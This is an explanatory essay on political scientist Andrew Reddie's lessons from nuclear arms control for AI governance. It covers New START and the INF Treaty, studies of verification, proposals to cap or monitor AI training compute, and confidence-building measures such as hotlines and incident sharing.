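# Andrew Reddie on what nuclear arms control teaches about governing AI

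## The nuclear treaties and what Reddie thinks made them work

Andrew Reddie is a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how new military technologies change relations between states. He earned his doctorate there in 2019, founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and works on nuclear weapons policy, cybersecurity and AI governance, according to *Andrew Reddie*, a profile from Sandia National Laboratories. In much of that work, he examines whether the agreements that limited nuclear weapons hold lessons for newer technologies, including AI. The answer depends on why those agreements worked when they did and why the last big one has now lapsed.

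Arms control means agreed limits on developing, testing, deploying or using weapons. Two countries that each promise to keep no more than a fixed number of missiles have an arms control agreement, even if both remain heavily armed. Nonproliferation aims to stop more states or groups from getting a weapon at all. The main nuclear agreement for this purpose is the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, which 191 states have joined. Under the treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material into bombs. A test ban forbids trial explosions, which makes it harder to develop new warheads with any confidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear test explosions, but it has never come into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not.

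Verification is how the parties to an agreement check on one another. In the treaties between Washington and Moscow, it started with satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means". Data exchanges and on-the-ground inspections came later, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019). The treaties also set up joint commissions where officials could raise doubts about each other's conduct. A confidence-building measure, by contrast, is a usually voluntary step that makes misunderstanding between rivals less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. The standard example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

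### What arms control is for

In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, the last remaining treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, for five years. Two months later, in *Beyond New START*, Reddie (2021) explained why governments sign such treaties. Reddie argued that arms control serves strategic purposes, and that a government accepts limits because it expects to be safer with them. In Reddie's view, people too often lump arms control together with disarmament and nonproliferation.

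Reddie claimed that arms control has three benefits. The first is stable deterrence. If neither side can build up a large advantage, neither has much reason to think it would gain by attacking first, a condition that strategists call strategic stability. A country that declares its forces and lets a rival count them also gives the rival credible information, which makes the kind of misjudgement that can start a war less likely. The second benefit is contact, because negotiating and running a treaty keeps officials from hostile countries dealing with each other for years. Third, arms control holds down spending, because each side can stop buying weapons to match the ones it fears the other is about to buy.

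Countries that dislike each other can still make these agreements work, but only while each thinks the bargain is worthwhile. Reddie stresses that individual countries negotiate, sign, extend and abandon the agreements, whatever good the agreements do for the world at large. He uses this to explain why New START survived in 2021, when another treaty had just collapsed.

### New START

New START came into force in February 2011. Each country could deploy 700 delivery vehicles (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 1,550 warheads on them. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither side could keep a large reserve and deploy it quickly. Some of the counting was arbitrary. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally keep their bomber weapons in storage and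 an inspector would find nothing to count, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Reddie thinks the treaty was extended because both governments wanted a ceiling at this top end of the competition. The ceiling let each country choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers and modernise all of them, while giving it a known limit to plan around. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath*, a post on the treaty's end, that both countries planned their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. That is decent but indirect evidence for the claim about spending, since nobody knows what either country would have spent without the treaty.

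Reddie also thought the treaty appealed to both sides because its verification was "not terribly onerous". The two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice, pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were. Each side had ten such visits a year, plus eight to places that held only undeployed systems. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites follow it.

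New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced. The Congressional Research Service, in *The New START Treaty* (2020), judged the newer system less costly and less complex. The inspections were no less thorough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Verification of New START*, pointed out that a single inspection sometimes gathered what had taken two under START I, and that Russia by then had far fewer sites to inspect.

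*Trust but Quantify*, a more recent paper by Wan, Miars and colleagues, makes Reddie's phrase look a little odd. It scores 31 agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, based on the number of mechanisms, how deep inspectors could go, and whether inspections happened automatically or the host could delay or refuse them. New START came second with 56.84, behind START I's 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a way to verify it, got 18.82. The scores came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and depend on weights the team chose, so the gap of under two points between the START treaties means little. But New START's far larger lead over the bottom of the table suggests that the two countries were monitoring each other closely.

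The two judgements are compatible if "onerous" refers to the expense and trouble of verification, while the Uppsala scores measure how far it reaches. New START let each side closely inspect the other's missiles, with a burden both were willing to accept. Reddie's remark is not evidence that light verification is enough for a treaty of this kind.

### The INF Treaty

Reddie's contrasting case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both had good reason to agree at the time. Soviet missiles threatened European capitals, and once NATO had deployed its own, Moscow faced the threat of a strike on its command posts with no warning.

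In later years, the total ban no longer suited the Russian government, although a ceiling on long-range warheads still did. Countries to Russia's south and east had medium-range missiles, and the treaty did not bind them. Reddie notes that Russia claimed it needed the banned weapons to defend itself.

In The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American side in the New START negotiations, put more weight on the inspections. Under the INF Treaty's terms, they stopped in May 2001, ten years after the two countries had finished destroying the missiles. Gottemoeller thought this left the treaty open to violation. Some time after 2010, American officials learned that Russia was developing a forbidden missile, the 9M-729. Gottemoeller raised it with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they never acknowledged that it existed. The United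 States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

Reddie's explanation and Gottemoeller's fit together fairly well. Russia's changed interests explain why it wanted the missile, and the absence of inspectors helps explain how its officials could deny having one for so long. It is much less clear whether continued inspections would have saved the treaty. They would probably have started the dispute earlier, but a government that has decided it needs a weapon can also turn inspectors away, as Russia did a few years later under New START.

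### How New START ended

Russia stopped facilitating American inspections in 2022 and refused to convene the treaty's joint commission. In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped providing notifications and exchanging data (U.S. State Department, *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report*, 2025). The United States withheld its data in response. Vladimir Putin's stated conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine, a demand unrelated to missile numbers.

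The limits largely held after verification stopped. According to the Federation of American Scientists, successive State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension. At worst, they reported, Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. This is what one would expect if Reddie is right that both sides wanted the limits for their own sake. But the evidence covers only three years. Loading extra warheads onto submarines takes many months, and American intelligence was still monitoring Russia by its own means, so we can't infer how long a limit would hold with no monitoring at all.

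In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never accepted the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic arsenals. If both loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, the arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks an increase that large is highly unlikely.

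In 2021, Reddie called it "an open question" whether anything like New START would exist beyond 2026, and warned policymakers against shelving arms control until 2025. As of December 2026, nothing like New START exists. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also set no timetable. In an editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format, and that the five established nuclear powers had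 held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

Sustained contact fared the worst of Reddie's three benefits. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia shut down the inspections and the commission. Contact continued while relations were tolerable but stopped around the time it would have been most useful.

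### Does verification make agreements last?

Reddie's doctoral dissertation, *Governing Insecurity* (2019), tried to generalise from more than two treaties. Reddie built the Arms Control Design Dataset, coding each agreement for its type, membership, kind of verification, and whether it had a sunset clause (a date on which it ends unless the parties renew it). Reddie then tested statistically whether these features were associated with compliance. Compliance is a better thing to test than survival, because the INF Treaty stayed in force for years while Russia was breaking it, and START I ended on schedule in 2009.

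In a master's thesis at the University of Denver, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), Jessica Budlong studied the related question of which agreements last. Budlong started from a list of 48 agreements compiled by the political scientist Sarah Kreps and kept the 29 that had entered into force. For each one, Budlong recorded, yes or no, whether it had verification, a body for settling disputes, a nuclear-armed member and a provision for transferring technology. An agreement counted as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years. Budlong then looked for combinations of features associated with long life. Having a nuclear-armed member and having a dispute body were each associated with it, and so, surprisingly, was a lack of verification. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification.

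Budlong says the method cannot show that leaving out verification makes an agreement last. The unverified group includes the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, voluntary clubs of exporters that had run for 47 and 46 years. Membership requires little of a government, so it has little reason to leave. Most of the verified agreements are treaties between Washington and Moscow over weapons that both cared about intensely, so comparing the two groups mostly means comparing easy promises with hard ones. Governments may also weaken monitoring when they doubt they will keep their own promises, a point Budlong takes from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. In that case, an agreement might last without inspections simply because its members had promised little.

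Budlong's measures also cause problems. New START would count as short-lived even though it lasted the full 15 years its text allowed. Most of the agreements that didn't fit Budlong's pattern were less than 24 years old, so they had not had time to qualify as long-lived. Budlong counted treaties as still in force if a successor had absorbed them. A yes-or-no code treats the INF Treaty as verified, although inspectors visited for only the first 13 of its 31 years. Budlong admits most of these problems and suggests a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates the risk of an agreement ending in each year and so can handle agreements that are still running.

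Budlong also quotes a result from Reddie's dissertation suggesting that stricter verification may not always go with better compliance. The risk of non-compliance was substantial both for agreements with no verification and for the most stringent agreements, which allow challenge inspections, where one party can demand access to a site it suspects. Budlong reads this as a hint that some middle level of verification works best. It could equally be that governments insist on challenge inspections when they already expect cheating. Budlong's thesis is also not a fully independent check on Reddie's work, since Reddie advised on its research design.

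The larger Uppsala count, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, shows a similar pattern. They sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provided, and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They use the term "independent verification" loosely, defining it by access for an independent body but including New START, whose inspectors worked for the two parties. The figures show when states made agreements, not how long the agreements lasted.

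Still, the verification scores from the same sprint show something close to Budlong's pattern when compared with what has happened since. The four highest scorers were START I, New START, the INF Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The first three have ended, and the United States left the fourth after three years. The Biological Weapons Convention, the Antarctic Treaty and the Seabed Treaty all scored under 19, and all are still in force. This doesn't mean that inspections caused the first group to fail. Wan and colleagues think that governments build strong verification when undetected cheating would be disastrous for them and they have no other way to discover it. Agreements made in those conditions deal with the most dangerous rivalries, and they are vulnerable when the rivalry changes.

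A fairer test would hold the parties and the weapons fixed and vary only the inspections. Two cases come close. After inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, Russia built a missile the treaty banned. After inspections under New START stopped, Russia stayed at or very near the limits until the treaty expired. The comparison is rough, because the INF violation came to light a decade or so after inspections ended, while New START had only a few years left to run. But the cases differ in the way Reddie pointed to in 2021, in that Russia still wanted New START's limits but no longer wanted the INF Treaty's.

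## Why limits on warheads do not transfer easily to AI

Washington and Moscow could cap their warheads because, for a long time, both wanted a ceiling and each could check the other's count. In the 2021 brief defending New START, Reddie doubted that either condition would hold for newer military technologies such as cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems. Reddie also argued that limits on these technologies would be harder to negotiate because more countries would have to agree than in a two-party treaty.

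Only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons, but many countries are working on the newer technologies, and cyber weapons are cheap enough that many states already have them. Having more parties makes it harder to settle what an agreement should cover and how it should work. As evidence, Reddie cites the trouble states have had establishing even norms (shared expectations about acceptable conduct, which need not be legally binding) for cyberspace and outer space.

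This obstacle is smaller for the most advanced AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. But an agreement between the two governments would not be enough, because private companies build most of the large models and other countries host many of the chips.

The second obstacle is political will, and Reddie's example is the hypersonic missile, which flies very fast and can manoeuvre within the atmosphere over long distances. In *Hypersonic Missiles*, published in January 2020 just after Russia announced its first deployment, Reddie argued that these weapons did not shift the strategic balance and that the United States had little to gain from deploying its own. Technical work since then has mostly supported this. Tracy (2021), in *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, found few meaningful advantages over existing missiles in speed, manoeuvrability, accuracy, stealth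 or getting past defences. Yet American policymakers were very worried about falling behind, according to *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022). In Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons*, physicists wrote that many of the claims about these weapons were exaggerated or false, but that belief in them was driving an arms race.

Reddie argues that leaders who think they need a weapon will be very hard to bring into negotiations, even if they are wrong. AI looks like a harder case than hypersonics because nobody seriously doubts that it is useful. A government that limited AI might also give up civilian benefits, a point Reddie made about the technologies behind autonomous systems.

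Limits on cyber capabilities would also be hard to verify. Arms treaties list types of weapon and set a number for each, and Reddie asked what the "numbers and types" of cyber capabilities would even be. A hundred copies of an attack program are no more dangerous than one, and anyone can make them in seconds. Showing the program to an inspector could also ruin it, because the other side would then fix the flaw it exploits.

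### What exactly would the treaty limit?

In a footnote to the brief, Reddie complained that many people who want arms control for emerging technologies struggle to define them or to consider how militaries use them. Reddie thought this problem was especially serious for AI, since some machine-learning techniques have been used since the 1960s.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2024 podcast interview *The Impact of AI on Warfare, With Andrew Reddie*, Reddie said that AI has no settled definition and that people discussing its governance tend to pretend that militaries have not yet deployed autonomous systems. He cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of roughly 55 to 80 such systems already in the field. The best example is missile defence, which has to react too fast for a person to supervise each shot. Reddie added that a missile defence system can look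 just like an offensive one from the outside. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore either outlaw defences that governments already rely on or need an exception that an inspector could hardly enforce.

The interviewer also asked about Lavender, a program Israel used to select targets. Reddie replied that the problem was the threshold people had set for choosing a target, and that the same kind of software could be set to reduce civilian casualties. If he is right, a treaty limiting the software would not address what people object to.

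### Chips as the scarce ingredient

Another approach, borrowed from nonproliferation, is to control an ingredient needed to build the technology. Reddie told the Council on Foreign Relations that students can walk into a library at Berkeley and learn, at least in theory, how to build an atomic bomb. They can't build one because they lack the materials and the machine tools. Small AI systems running on a drone or a sensor have no comparable bottleneck, and Reddie called them "very, very easy" to make. Foundation models, the large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, are limited by their need for a great deal of computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Reddie named training data as a second limit.

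This is the reasoning behind American controls on Nvidia's chip exports to China. Reddie expected Nvidia to keep designing chips that fall just under whatever threshold the government sets.

Chips are also a poor match for uranium in some ways. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports two differences raised by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, other people can run the model without repeating the training, which has no nuclear equivalent.

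In August 2023, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and Reddie's lab, judged hardware controls "likely to be insufficient for preventing misuse". They gave four reasons:

- Better algorithms get the same performance from fewer chips.
- Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, adapts a finished model to a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost.
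- Companies sell access to their models over the internet, so a user needs no special chips at all.
- Anyone can download an open-source model.

They also noted that denying a state new technology does not change how it uses the technology it already has. Most of these reasons concern people using or adapting existing models, so they are strong objections to chip controls as a way to stop misuse, but weaker objections to using chips to monitor who is training the largest new models. The main worry for that kind of monitoring is better algorithms.

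### A cap on training runs

Suppose two countries agreed that neither would train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total for a training run is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds.

If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, ten thousand of them would reach the cap in about 290 days, and a hundred thousand in about 29 days. So an inspector cannot tell whether a country kept the rule just by counting its chips. The inspector also has to know what the chips were doing, and for how long.

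| | New START's warhead cap | A cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the count | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each bomber | Arithmetic operations in a single run |
| Location | Missile, submarine and bomber bases | Data centres, perhaps several working together |
| What an inspector can see | The number of objects on a chosen missile | Buildings, chips and power use, but operations only through logs or monitoring devices |
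| What falls outside the count | Stored warheads, extra bomber weapons, shorter-range nuclear weapons | Hidden clusters, efficient smaller runs, later fine-tuning, extra computing when the model is in use |

A warhead still exists when an inspector arrives, but a training run may already be over. Once the run ends, the data centre looks just as it did before, and the finished model fits on a few storage drives.

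New START's count was also far from exact, as its rule for bombers showed. But both sides knew roughly how large the error was, and it barely changed over the life of the treaty. The error in a compute cap would grow as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a country could match today's largest legal model with an eighth of the permitted computing.

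Nuclear inspectors could also measure what they needed to know. Under the INF Treaty, they had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount how experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no instrument can comparably measure what harm an AI system might do. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts would all accept.

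### Three inspections or seven

When states cannot agree on how to verify a ban, they may leave out the part that is hardest to check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verification required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests everywhere except underground.

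Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this episode as a warning for AI. He argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. Opponents of a full ban could also exaggerate the doubt. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a big enough underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

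Daley expects the same fight over any compute threshold. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret run the system must catch, how fast, and with what probability. They would also have to decide when several smaller runs count as one. Some objections would expose real flaws, and others would come from people who wanted no agreement at all.

His test case is milder than a cap. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let monitors follow it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-resistant records, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Both countries could keep building larger models, but it would be harder for either to surprise the other. Daley assumes that both would want this but admits that they may not. A country that expects a lead in AI to last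 would have little reason to declare its training runs.

### Detection against disclosure

Governments refuse inspections partly because inspectors see more than they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) built a general theory on this problem in *Dual Use Deception*. An agreement has to reveal enough for the other side to detect cheating without disclosing secrets that would help it in a war. They argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about things unrelated to the inspection.

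They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Long-range missiles changed category during the Cold War. Talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and looked nothing like space launchers, so the Americans dropped the demand and the two countries agreed on limits. In nuclear power, a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But such plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else.

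Satellites had both problems by the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many other things. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems the "dead zone". They expect AI to fall into it because the signs of military use are hidden in code that states will not show to rivals.

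That forecast goes beyond their evidence. AI is not one of the 24 cases, and they excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons. The missile example also shows that the military and civilian forms of a technology can become more distinct over time, although long-range rockets always had few uses and so never posed the second problem that AI does. Their treatment of hypersonic vehicles fits Reddie's reading fairly well. They judged that other factors had made limits unattractive, so the lack of an agreement is weak evidence about whether inspection would have worked.

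Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Clusters are big, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. But the same cluster may serve commercial products and intelligence work, and the records that prove compliance could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips or where its bottlenecks are. AI makes this worse because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same records. A government that fears this will hand over less, so its rival has more doubts and demands more access, which deepens the fear.

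### Could machines do the inspecting?

One way out is to let computers see the secrets and tell people only the verdict. In a 2025 report, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how this might work:

1. While an AI company trains or runs a model, trusted hardware records a short code for all the data and software involved. The code reveals nothing about them, but nobody can later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
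2. The company sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the rival governments have built and secured together.
3. Programs there confirm that the data matches the codes, test whether the company kept the rules, and release only the result.

The hardware in the first step could be part of the AI chips, some of which already have suitable features, or separate equipment on the network cables between them. Both sides would have to inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously.

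Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites and that algorithms improve fast, both of which make verification harder. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly concludes that verifying an agreement on AI in nuclear forces would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

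Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the hardware in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They describe six separate ways to check on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Three rely on chips or attached devices, and a determined state could probably get around these until research makes substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a run stayed below some number of operations does not prove that the limit made anyone safer.

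In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject AI arms control entirely. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in it. They think the things that matter are computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that none of these can be inspected or capped. They also expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law. Instead of arms control, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. They say the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that contains the category-error argument, and that they edited it.

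The phishing example is a good objection to any treaty that tries to control how people use a model. It is a weaker objection to a rule about training, which needs a large installation whatever the model is for. Their remedy also depends on tracking chips, and they concede that this currently works badly. They cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. If governments can learn to track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, they could use some of the same methods to monitor an agreement.

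The main disagreement is about political will. Harack and colleagues say their system will not exist unless governments want it, while Dodge and Hochberg are sure that Beijing will never want it. Better hardware can't settle that, but it could make an agreement less risky for governments already interested in one.

Hatz shows that these arguments have become common. In 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, verification is a dominant theme of the proposals for treaties and institutions. Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is general-purpose software, built largely by private companies, whose dangers are still in dispute. Hatz replies that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, for example by showing which nuclear methods would fail for AI. Reddie's 2021 brief is best read this way because he identifies what made New START work and then asks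 whether the newer technologies have the same features.

Some of the works Hatz reviewed are more hopeful than Reddie was. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker argued that the difficulties might be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and prepare early. Others thought formal verification might prove unworkable and turned to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures. Reddie had similarly suggested in 2021 that such measures, or joint declarations of norms, might suit emerging technologies better than older treaty designs.

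## The 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures for AI

Reddie helped draw up a list of confidence-building measures for AI two years after suggesting that such measures might suit new technologies better than treaties. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who heard presentations and then split into groups to design measures for foundation models. The proceedings came out in August 2023 with 23 named authors. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI is listed first and Reddie second, in order of contribution.

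Shoker and colleagues report what the participants proposed and doubted, not the results of an experiment. The 23 authors wrote as individuals rather than on behalf of their employers. Ten worked for AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face), and none listed a Chinese or Russian institution. The proposals are therefore largely a Western guess about what rivals might accept.

### Why start with voluntary measures

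Shoker and colleagues argue that governments can put confidence-building measures in place sooner than a treaty. A few parties can agree on a measure without waiting for others, which saves time and money on bargaining. Because the measures are usually voluntary, a government that would not stake its credibility on a treaty may still join. The parties can also revise them easily, which matters for AI because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A measure can start small and grow into formal rules.

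The workshop proceedings add that UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover only weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is not a weapon, but an error in its summary could affect a military decision.

Europe offers a good precedent for voluntary measures that led to verifiable ones. Thirty-five states agreed in 1975 to voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. An agreement in 1986 added measures the parties could verify, and another in 1990 included on-site inspections, as Ioana Puscas recounts in a report for UNIDIR, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*. But voluntary measures don't always lead to verification. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange voluntary declarations, and they still have no agreed way to verify compliance with the treaty.

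Shoker and colleagues concede that measures which are easy to change are also easy to abandon. Russia stopped sending notifications under New START even though the treaty was legally binding, and a government would have even less to lose by abandoning a voluntary promise. Some states also worry that voluntary measures will become a substitute for law. Puscas notes that Pakistan, among others, told UN talks on autonomous weapons that such measures should complement binding rules and not replace them.

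In the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and could decide by themselves what to tell each other. Private companies develop most foundation models, and they hold the test results and records of failures. A government may not know what models built in its own country can do, which leaves its diplomats with little to offer a rival. For this reason, Reddie, Shoker and Walker called the involvement of non-governmental groups "essential" in a summary they published that September.

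### Hotlines

A hotline lets leaders ask who or what caused an incident before they respond. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. AI makes that question harder to answer, because an attack might come from a deliberate order, a malfunction, or an operator who trusted a wrong output.

Shoker and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew kept treating it as one even after the system corrected itself. The commander of a nearby American ship had concluded that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement and said nothing. A call between Washington and Tehran would have come too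 late to save the airliner, but it might have helped afterwards to explain that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack, if Iran's leaders had been willing to believe it.

The workshop's main evidence that hotlines can fail came from the Chinese balloon incident a few months earlier. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, according to the South China Morning Post. The Chinese ministry confirmed this five days later, saying that the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

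The hotline equipment worked, but Chinese officials did not always respond. *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune, explains that under a 2008 agreement, one capital requests a call between senior officials and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the United States, recalled that Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings, but when the matter was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, nobody answered the phone, and officials did not speak until about a day later.

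American analysts have offered two explanations in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, thinks China's military sees openness as a disadvantage because it wants American forces near its coast to feel nervous, and a reliable hotline would make their patrols safer. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks Chinese officers fear blame and do not want to give their superiors bad news.

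If Green is right, China has less reason to refuse calls about an AI accident, since a warning about a malfunctioning model does little to make American patrols easier. China might still refuse when the accident involves a military system. If Cha is right, the subject of the call matters less than whether the person answering has permission to speak. Reddie, Shoker and Walker recommended that any plan for these measures give clear authority to the staff who run them. Sedney's account suggests that the Chinese staff on the 2008 line had very little authority.

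Shoker and colleagues concluded that hotlines may work only if both sides share a view of the dangers and believe that talking reduces them. They also worried that with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis calls between the other two. U.S. contact with Moscow supports their point about shared beliefs. In February 2023, the month Russia suspended New START, the White House still told the Kremlin in advance about President Biden's unannounced trip to Kyiv. Green traces this habit of communicating to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which convinced both governments that they needed to be able to talk.

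### The other five measures

Incident sharing means telling others about failures and near misses, so that they can avoid them and don't mistake an accident for an attack. Airlines and hospitals already do this. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which included notification of naval exercises. Workshop participants proposed a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps run by something like the emergency response teams that handle computer attacks. The participants could not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to check a report without exposing trade secrets and users' data.

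The lack of a definition may be the smallest of these problems. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, participants noted that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. Motivating states to take part is harder. Puscas found that states' declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention were few and inconsistent, and that unwillingness was a bigger and more persistent obstacle than a lack of trained staff. Honest mistakes also do damage, because a rival that spots an error in a declaration may suspect a lie even if the cause was poor coordination between two agencies.

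System cards, and similar documents called model cards and transparency reports, describe what an AI system is for, where it fails, and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. They resemble the documentation that aerospace and drug companies produce. A card can help outsiders interpret strange behaviour after the fact, as in 2021, when a UN report described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon and experts argued over whether it had acted by itself. But outsiders often can't check a card, because many cards describe the original model, while the public can use only a version with further safety training. A military rival also has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.

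Content provenance and watermarks are measures against forged evidence. In March 2022 a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has developed a standard for attaching a cryptographically protected record of origin and edits to a file. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, and it is easier to defeat. Paraphrasing can remove it from text, and compression can sometimes erase it from an image. Forgers can also add a watermark to authentic material, so a government could try to pass off a real recording as a fake.

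Shoker and colleagues expect some states to resist provenance tools because they prefer to be hard to identify. But a government can mark its own diplomatic messages without anyone else's agreement, so provenance is one of the few measures on the list that do not require a rival's cooperation.

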